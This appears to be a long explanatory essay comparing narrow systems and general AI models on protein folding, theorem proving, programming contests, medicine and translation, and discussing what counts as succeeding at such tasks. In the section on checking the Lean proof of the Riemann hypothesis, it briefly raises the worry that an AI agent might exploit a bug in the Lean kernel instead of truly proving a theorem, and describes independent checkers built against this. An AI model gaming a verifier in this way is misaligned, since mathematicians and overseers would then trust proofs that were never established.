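CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a "performance plateau" and built its next contest around the unsolved problems. Specialised systems have continued to improve. Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's drug-discovery company, announced in February 2026 that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test with drug-like molecules. ESMFold2, an open-source system, came out in May along with an atlas of structures that Callaway and Naddaf (2026) describe in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a Chinese team came first in several categories of the 2026 contest, including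 antibody complexes, with a program that runs several prediction systems and chooses among their answers. A first place doesn't show how close the predictions were to experiment.

General models can now do some of this work too, but much less accurately on their own. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested twelve coding agents on proteins from the 2024 contest without letting them use other neural networks. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. For proteins with no similar known structure, the agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models mostly remember what they have seen. Recall can't fully explain their abilities, since Tu (2026) found in *Claude was trained on protein sequences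 at scale* that the latest Claude models could predict amino acids in proteins first published after their training, although this is a different task from predicting a protein's shape.

An agent can run the specialised programs, just as it can run a chess engine. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that Claude designed new proteins to bind 15 targets. Laboratory tests confirmed binding for 14 of them, and 22% to 35% of the individual designs worked. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, points out that Claude did this by directing tools protein designers already used, with very long instructions on how to run such a project. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes the high success rate mainly to the instruction to score designs with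 ESMFold2. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported evidence of binding for five targets, using designs the models had produced by reasoning and writing code.

These success rates are some of the most concrete evidence of an effect on drug development, but binding is an early step, and a drug must also be safe and work in patients. In biology, the effect is easiest to see in everyday laboratory work. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million free predictions, which researchers have used in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. In the 2024 contest, computed models helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the experimental structures. None of this evidence shows how much structure prediction has sped up biology.

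### What people supplied

AlphaFold 2 depended on a great deal of earlier human work. Researchers had worked out the 100,000 known protein structures and put them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. If each structure took six months, that is 50,000 years of labour. Others had collected protein sequences, and the largest set that AlphaFold 2 searched contained more than two billion.

AlphaZero needed no such records, because a program can use the rules of chess to determine who won. A program has no comparably quick way to check whether it has the right shape for a protein. The new methods fail on RNA, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably that far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are known.

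People also supplied the question, the scoring rule and the design of the network, including the idea of comparing amino acids three at a time. DeepMind's choice of problem also mattered. Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the company had picked one where it could "show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". By the summer of 2026 DeepMind had dissolved the team, which did not surprise Moult because the team had done what it set out to do.

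A narrow system can make a major scientific contribution when people have already posed the problem, gathered the data and agreed on how to score an answer. Running a research programme, which some newer AI systems attempt, also involves deciding what to ask and noticing when the question is wrong. Researchers originally stated the folding problem on the assumption that each protein has one working shape. Biologists later found that many have several, which AlphaFold 2 could not have revealed because its designers had trained it to predict the single most likely structure.

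## Mathematical proof

In the autumn of 2026, general models proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. No specialised theorem prover had proved anything nearly as deep, though researchers had been building them for seventy years. General models thus surpassed specialised programs at proof, as they had at translation. In chess, the best specialised program still beats every general model.

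### Early expectations

In the same 1957 speech as their chess prediction, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. With Cliff Shaw they had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that used rules of thumb modelled on human reasoning. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. The logician Hao Wang thought it unnecessary to imitate human reasoning, and by 1960 he had a program that followed a fixed procedure for logic and proved more than 200 of the treatise's theorems in a few minutes.

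The physicist Roger Penrose thought that no computational procedure could ever match human mathematicians. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) relies on Gödel's theorem, which implies that any consistent set of rules covering arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argued that a mathematician can see that this statement is true, and so can't just be following the rules. The usual reply is that the mathematician sees this only by assuming that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows whether the rules of their own thinking are consistent. Penrose's view is also stronger than the claim that proving theorems requires general intelligence, because it would rule out any computer, however general its abilities.

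Those who expected computers to succeed disagreed about what kind of program it would take. The mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would be better than people at proving theorems by the end of the 21st century. In 2022 he began a project to write programs that search for proofs the way mathematicians do, without using machine learning. Christian Szegedy, then at Google, came close to the equivalence claim in 2020 when he argued that a system that learned mathematics by translating the literature into formal proofs would be a promising route to general AI.

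### Four colours and eight days

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. People supplied every idea in the proof, and a computer checked the cases. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of them. The computer then spent about 1,200 hours checking that, for each arrangement, a four-colouring of some smaller map leads to a four-colouring of the whole map. The smallest map needing five colours could therefore be coloured with four, which is a contradiction, so no such map exists.

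Twenty years later a program found a proof by itself. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations imply all the ordinary laws of "or" and "not". Two of them state that order and grouping make no difference to "or". The third is

not(not(*x* or *y*) or not(*x* or not *y*)) = *x*.

Several good mathematicians had tried and failed to determine whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, took about eight days to prove that they are. It derived new equations by substituting equals for equals, gave priority to shorter ones, and eventually reached one that earlier work had shown to be sufficient for the proof.

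The Robbins problem showed that a program with no general understanding could find a proof that experts had failed to find. But the problem suited the program unusually well because it can be stated in three lines. Most theorems depend on hundreds of earlier definitions and results, and a program that simply derives consequences from them soon has far too many to search.

### From specialised provers to general models

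Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, presented in January 2024, proves theorems in geometry. A conventional program first derives everything that follows from a diagram. If that doesn't yield a proof, a small language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

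AlphaProof followed in July and was less restricted. DeepMind trained it much as it had trained AlphaZero, but to prove theorems in the proof-checking language Lean instead of playing games. Lean determined whether an attempt had succeeded, as the rules of chess had for AlphaZero. Together with a new version of AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42 points at the 2024 Olympiad, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

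A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score of 35 with general reasoning models, which read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the students' time limit. In 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who often disagree, had estimated the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025. Christiano put it at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

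Olympiad problems, unlike research problems, have known solutions that take a strong student an hour or two. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Willison (2025), found that AI could help an expert get unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". That was no longer true by May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI said that the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and that the company had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* quotes Gowers as saying that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close". The proof used advanced number theory, which PixelMind AI noted that mathematicians seldom connect with this kind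 of geometry, so a prover built for geometry probably would not have tried that approach.

### Matrix multiplication

Three successive AI systems worked on faster ways to multiply square matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes 8 multiplications for two-by-two matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 7. Since the entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, doubling the size multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, and the work for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows like *n*^2.81 instead of *n*³. In general, a method that multiplies *k*-by-*k* matrices with *m* multiplications gives an exponent of log *m* / log *k*.

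DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for matrix multiplication algorithms as a game in which fewer moves meant fewer multiplications, and learned to play it using AlphaZero's methods. For four-by-four matrices it found an algorithm with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for Strassen's method used twice, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In AlphaEvolve (2025), a large language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found an algorithm with 48 multiplications that also works for ordinary numbers. It could be applied to any problem for which people could write a scoring program, and it improved on the best known answer for about a fifth of some fifty mathematical problems.

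Neither system changed the best known exponent. Their recipes give about 2.78 and 2.79, while mathematicians had already reached about 2.37 by theoretical arguments. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With that exponent, doubling the size of very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 4 for the exponent of 2 that many researchers had expected. To rule out an exponent of 2, the proof has to cover every possible recipe, so no search through recipes could have found it.

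### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that if *a* and *b* are even natural numbers, so is *a* + *b*. The other three lines prove this by calling the halves of *a* and *b* *r* and *s* and giving *r* + *s* as half of the sum, with a routine called omega filling in the arithmetic. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each of them. Someone who trusts the kernel only has to understand the first two lines and the definition of "even".

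The same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, whose Lean proof runs to 17 million lines. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks, which follow questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted a few days earlier:

1. The formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by it. This one was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
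2. The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it.
3. The code must prove that statement and not one that merely looks similar. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof must not exploit a bug in the kernel. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted it.

The last check had become more pressing during 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, including some in the kernel, and that people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unprompted. He finished his own checker just in time, and it comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

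People still have to check the statement, which can contain errors as easy to miss as the nonexistent number that Lean's command sets to 0. But most of the labour of writing a proof in Lean, which used to be slow, expert work, has gone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a team of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. When the company Axiom Math formalised a classification theorem spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

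### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given about 4,000 problems to an internal model and selected the 372 based on the results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems it tried. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

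Later that month an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. Waves can focus very sharply, but according to the conjecture they do so only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the proof, along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief about how slow any method for satisfying logical formulas must be. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis was true.

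Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This is Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that no method using only additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix in polynomial time. The permanent differs from the determinant only in its signs. For a two-by-two matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Yet a computer can find the determinant of a 50-by-50 matrix in roughly 50³ = 125,000 steps, while the best known methods for the permanent need about 2⁵⁰, or a thousand trillion.

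According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's proof gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* log *n*), both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of *n*, so the permanent takes more than polynomial time. Both are still far below 2ⁿ. Lance Fortnow (2026), another complexity theorist, called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*. It does not settle whether P equals NP, because ordinary programs can do more with numbers than add and multiply them.

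Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, from 1859, locates the zeros of a certain function, and their location limits how irregularly the primes are spread. One of OpenAI's October papers had already shown that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). The Riemann hypothesis lowers this bound to roughly √*x*. For *x* = 10²⁴, the possible error falls from about 10²¹ to about 10¹².

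### Who chose the problems, and who steered

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the Riemann hypothesis. He says he suggested combining two ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He traces one starting point to an argument in OpenAI's October release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted these months of expert guidance with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's results.

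For VP ≠ VNP, people seem to have done much less. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, an internal research version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated it into Lean, and Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. The range is wide:

| Result | System | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May 2026 | General OpenAI model | Included the problem in a test set |
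| Navier–Stokes equations, September | About 10,000 OpenAI agents | Pointed them at the unsolved Millennium Prize problems |
| Most of OpenAI's release of 6 October | One agent per result | Wrote one prompt |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic) | Internal version of Claude | Chose the problem, helped with the presentation |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Chose the problem, guided the early search |
| Faster minimum spanning trees, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Verified and simplified the argument |

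The resources required varied just as much. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in the millions of dollars. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most needed only one prompt. OpenAI also describes its proofs of local smoothing and the matrix exponent as AI-generated.

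Human guidance may well have been essential to the Riemann proof, but it can't explain the others. Specialisation can't explain them either. GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the main ideas for finding minimum spanning trees (the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network), is a model that anyone can use for email or holiday plans. As with translation, mathematical proof requires general intelligence only if these models have it.

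### Why mathematics suited the models

A wrong proof wastes only computing time, and Lean can reject it with certainty. A developer can therefore run thousands of attempts, keep the valid ones and train the next model on them. Laboratory experiments don't produce results this quickly. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's fear that the same methods will work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research itself. Yudkowsky also recalls that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected one in 2035.

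Easy checking is probably only part of the explanation. The Olympiad models of 2025 wrote their proofs in English, and more than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof. If the models had been producing plausible nonsense for Lean to filter out, experts would have found many more than three proofs to withdraw. The models also had an enormous literature to learn from. A number theorist quoted by Kakaes says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, which is more than most specialists ever learn.

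### Understanding, questions and theories

Nobody yet fully understands the Riemann proof, including Alpöge, who released only the Lean code because the written version exceeded 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still relies on thirteen steps it does not prove. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the paper presenting an AI proof in his own field spent too long on routine preparations and then introduced the crucial idea as if it were obvious. The Lean version gave him no understanding at all.

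Mathematicians had the same trouble with the four-colour theorem. William Thurston wrote in 1994 that few of them had doubted the result, but they wanted to understand why it was true. OpenAI partly acknowledges this problem by calling its manuscripts "raw research data", and it has asked experts to organise groups to study them. The difficulty of understanding these proofs may be temporary, since a shorter version of the Riemann proof appeared within five days and models can also help simplify proofs.

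Choosing which problems to work on is a larger gap. According to OpenAI's summary of a March 2026 discussion, the mathematician Terence Tao and OpenAI's Mark Chen both thought that frontier research still depended on human judgment and careful goal-setting. Much of what they said about solving problems was soon out of date, but people did choose every problem in the table above. Anthropic (2026) argued in a February roundup that evaluators would have to ask models which problems are worth solving, as well as setting problems for them. Developers have mostly asked models for proofs, so there is little evidence either way about how well models would choose.

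The models invent tools when a proof needs them. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that the argument for local smoothing depends on a newly constructed equation. Building a theory is a different job. When Valiant defined VP and VNP, he gave other people a way to think about which calculations are hard, and they spent decades finding out how useful it was. Lean can check any proof about those two classes, but not whether they were worth defining, so a developer who wanted to train a model to make such definitions would have no quick score to train it on.

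## Were these tasks beaten by narrow systems or by general models?

Narrow systems were the first to beat the best players at chess, Go and *Jeopardy!*, and the first to predict protein structures accurately. General models were the first to match professional translators and to settle major conjectures in mathematics. What this split means depends on the word "general", which people use for four different things:

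- A system that does many tasks. Gemini can translate a contract and then explain a photograph. This is the sense in "general model".
- A learning method that works for many tasks. AlphaZero's procedure learned chess, Go and shogi, but each network it produced could play only one of them.
- Broad training data. RoBERTa had learned from a large and varied collection of text before its developers trained it to resolve pronouns, and the finished system still did nothing else.
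- The people who built the system. Deep Blue's engineers had general intelligence and used it to decide what makes a chess position good.

The claim that a task requires general intelligence is only worth arguing about if it concerns the system that does the task. Someone could defend Hofstadter by saying that chess took general intelligence because the engineers who built the chess programs had it. By that standard, opening a can also takes general intelligence, because a person had to invent the can opener.

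The table uses "narrow" in that sense.

| Task and standard | First to reach it | Narrow? | Best in 2026 | Narrow? | Claim that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: beat the world champion | Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | Stockfish | Yes | Requirement |
| Go: beat one of the best players | AlphaGo, 2016 | Yes | Programs such as KataGo | Yes | Requirement, timing |
| Quiz questions: beat *Jeopardy!* champions | Watson, 2011 | Yes | General models | No | Requirement |
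| Winograd schemas: match people | RoBERTa, 2019 | Yes | No clear leader | – | Requirement |
| Photographs: name objects as well as a trained person | Convolutional networks, 2015 | Yes | No clear leader | – | Requirement |
| Photographs: explain the joke | GPT-4, 2023 | No | General models | No | Timing |
| Conversation: pass for a person for five minutes | GPT-4.5, 2025 | No | General models | No | None |
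| First ARC puzzles: beat the average person | o3, 2024 | No | General models | No | None |
| Translation: match professionals in many languages | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | No | General models | No | Timing |
| Protein structure: come close to experiment | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Yes | Specialised programs | Yes | None made |
| Proof: settle a major conjecture | OpenAI model, 2026 | No | General models | No | Timing |

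The last column leaves out the equivalence claim. Nobody has turned Deep Blue or AlphaFold 2 into a general intelligence, but hardly anyone has tried, and a failed attempt wouldn't prove that it can't be done.

Narrow systems still lead in chess, Go and protein structure, where the problems and answers aren't naturally text. Their designers could build the network around a board or a table of amino-acid pairs. General models lead in tasks that people do in language, including mathematics. This pattern is tentative because it is based on only eleven rows.

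### What a general model's success leaves open

Even when a general model is the first to do a task, the task may not require general intelligence, because a narrow system that nobody has built might also be able to do it.

Chess shows how easily one could wrongly conclude that a task requires a general model. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated the strength of several language models on the Lichess website's rating scale, where the median grandmaster has 2,730. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out at 2,201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2,071. If nobody had ever written a chess engine, Gemini would be one of the strongest chess machines in the world, and good chess might seem to require a general model.

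The ARC puzzles are a case where a narrow competitor to general models appeared late. Every AI system did badly on the second version at first, but a small network trained from scratch can now solve about a third of it. Such a network was presumably possible from the start.

The lack of a narrow system that matches general models is stronger evidence that a task requires generality if people have tried hard to build one. For mathematical proof they tried for seventy years, so their failure is some evidence. But no specialised prover had nearly as much computing power or training text as the general models of 2026. Companies have little reason to build one that does, because they can sell a general model to mathematicians, translators and programmers. A fair test would compare a general model with one of the same size trained only on mathematics.

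### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) provides the cleanest direct comparison. OpenAI turned o1, a general reasoning model, into a contest specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

The specialist had extra training on programming problems and followed a strategy designed entirely by people. It split each problem into the parts that earn separate marks and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It then ran the programs on 256 test inputs it had generated, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups using a method people had tuned on earlier olympiads. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

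The specialist scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. It would have scored 156 if 50 of its programs had been picked at random. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, which wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

During training, o3 learned its own way to check programs. When a fast program was hard to verify, it often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs. This replaced much of what the engineers had built by hand.

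On the contest website CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1,673, a specialised version of o1 had 2,214, and the general model o3 had 2,724. Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, and o3 was rated another 510 points higher. Because o3 had far more training than either of the others, its lead over the specialist may not be due to its generality.

Hand-made strategies also remained useful. Engineers at Nvidia used similar grouping and ranking to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025).

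### Medicine, science and translation

Medical models follow the same pattern. Researchers usually find that a medical model outperforms the general model it was made from. *Medmarks* (2026) reports gains on most of its tests, and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports improvements of about 17% and 20% for two small models. But in the second study, an untuned general model, Qwen3-8B, had the best average. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), the general model GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model.

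Most comparisons that favour general models are between large new models and smaller or older specialised ones. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* therefore warns that these results don't show that medical training is ineffective. The comparisons that favour specialising use the same starting model for both versions, which is a better test, though the specialised version has also had more training.

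The largest dispute concerns OpenEvidence, a language model for doctors that was trained on medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study led by Eric Oermann of NYU Langone in which three general models beat OpenEvidence. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the published test questions. The team therefore added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries and had doctors grade the answers blind, and OpenEvidence still lost. The company demanded a retraction and alleged a conflict of interest, but Oermann stands by the study.

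*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) then found the opposite. In the study, 149 doctors compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 15%, with the rest tied. OpenEvidence also beat Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

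But the 620 main questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys and paid the doctors. OpenEvidence's lead shrank but didn't disappear on questions from a public benchmark. Judging from the two studies together, I think the choice of questions matters at least as much as the choice of system. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

In science, *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested models on questions about real experimental evidence. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models 25.0%, again with no control for size. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. Its developers trained a very large general science model on the same biological data as an earlier specialised model, but first rewrote the data in more fluent prose. On one protein task, the large model scored 78 and the specialised one 3. The developers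 credit both the large model's size and its general reasoning, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The contest is closer in translation. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) presents a specialised translator that uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. In the company's own tests, it averaged 88.5 out of 100, slightly ahead of every general model that answered without reasoning first. General models that reasoned first scored up to 94.1, but the top scorer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also one of the two automatic judges. On knowledge-heavy texts, the specialised translator fell behind large general models, even those that didn't reason first, as Bar-Hillel would have expected.

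### Specialised models that came from general ones

Many of today's specialised systems began as general models. Kocmi and colleagues report that most of the 36 entries in the 2025 translation competition used large language models, which the entrants had usually trained further for translation. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger general model, a technique known as distillation. The small model may be useless outside its task.

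Such a model refutes the claim, as stated, that the task requires general intelligence, since the system doing the task is narrow. It is less help to a society that would prefer not to build general intelligence, because somebody had to build the general model first. If that model had general intelligence, the narrow system became available only after someone had taken the risk the society wanted to avoid. Such a society needs to know whether anyone could have made the narrow system without a general one.

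Bhaskar and colleagues partly answered this question for chess. Their model, QUEEN, connects a small general language model to the network of Leela, a strong chess engine, so that it can explain its moves in English. They first trained QUEEN on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Then they had QUEEN explain the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, used another language model to merge those explanations into one for the current position, and trained QUEEN on the merged explanation. After seven rounds, QUEEN's rating was 2,697, more than 600 points above Sol's.

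Most of the model's chess skill therefore can't have come from Sol and must have come from narrow engines. General models supplied the English. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Sol's explanations with templates filled in from Stockfish's evaluations, the model's rating after three rounds was higher, at 2,497 instead of 2,346. When they removed Leela's network from an early version, its rating fell from 1,782 to 514.

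Models for contest programming and medicine have no equivalent of Leela to learn from. The specialised models in these fields start from general ones, and nobody has shown that this starting point is unnecessary.

### The bitter lesson

People often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) as a reason to expect general models to win. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes these programs. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could use almost unlimited computing.

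In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton uses "general" to describe methods rather than systems. One of the essay's main examples is Deep Blue, which could only play chess. His argument therefore predicts that o3's learned strategies would overtake hand-made ones, as they did, but not that one model would do every task.

Large language models only partly fit Sutton's lesson. They use enormous amounts of computing, as it recommends, but they learn from what people have written. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". He has since co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, its founders consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

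AlphaFold 2 is harder to reconcile with Sutton's lesson. Its designers built it to compare amino acids three at a time, and it won by a wide margin. Sutton could reply that built-in knowledge still helps at this early stage.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) makes the case for specialised systems. It accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes knowledge of a subject from focus on it. It argues that as computing gets cheaper, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

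They give three main reasons. A system with limited capacity can perform better by using that capacity on fewer tasks. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each of them, if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. And according to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no learning method is best for every possible problem, so a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others.

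The theorem doesn't fully support Goldfeder and colleagues' argument because it covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, whereas translation, programming and mathematics have a great deal in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can also improve performance on each of them. If such training usually did more harm than good, general models could hardly have overtaken specialised translation and theorem-proving systems.

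The argument from limited capacity is stronger, and the clearest evidence for it is cost. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, a medical version of Google's general Gemma 3, which interpreted medical images better than much larger general models did. Its smallest version cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. A hospital that only needs its scans read has good reason to prefer MedGemma, even if a general model could learn to do the same.

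## What counts as solving a task that was said to need general intelligence

Whether a task needs general intelligence often depends on what counts as success, and few of the people who claimed that a task needed it said what they would accept. In medical imaging, for example, the standard depends on how the system is used. If a hospital uses MedGemma to sort scans for a radiologist to check, good average performance is enough. If the system is to work alone, the hospital also has to know how often it misses a tumour, and in which patients.

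### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a program prepares tax returns, each of which takes 100 steps, and gets 99% of the steps right. A test that marks every step separately would score it at 99%. But if one wrong step makes the whole return wrong and the errors are independent, the program gets only about 37% of the returns right (0.99¹⁰⁰). To get 99% of them right, it would have to make about a hundredth as many errors.

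The pattern of errors matters too. If the program does nine in ten returns perfectly and gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the rest, its accuracy per step is still 99%, but 90% of its returns are right. If its errors were independent, it would get about as many returns right by noticing nine in ten of its mistakes and redoing those steps. An accountant who got 1% of steps wrong and never noticed would spoil most returns, so a fair comparison has to let both the person and the program check their work.

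The length of task an AI model can be said to handle depends on the success rate required, as figures from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR gives models software tasks that people have also done, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. Someone could use the same curve to argue either that the model did nearly two days' work or that nobody should rely on it for more than an hour.

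If Opus had made errors at a constant rate, as the tax program does, its 80% horizon would have been about 4 hours 40 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon is much shorter, which suggests that it failed some fairly short tasks while completing some long ones. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds. This estimate is too far outside the data to take literally, since a few faulty tasks would be enough to distort it, but it shows how much the horizon depends on the pass mark.

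### Inputs, people and help

KataGo beats every professional at ordinary Go but loses to amateurs who know the ring attack, and the best translation models match professionals on average but fail most of the Last Translation Benchmark. Whether ordinary performance or these failures matter more depends on who chooses the inputs. Average performance matters more for translating a hotel website, since nobody wrote the text to fool a translator. But fraudsters look for weak spots in a bank's security system, so adversarial testing of that system is close to ordinary use.

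A worst-case standard is less suitable for testing the claim that a task requires general intelligence, because people don't meet it either. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and no translator can handle every sentence. Testers who search for items that machines fail should search equally hard for items that people fail, or the comparison will favour people.

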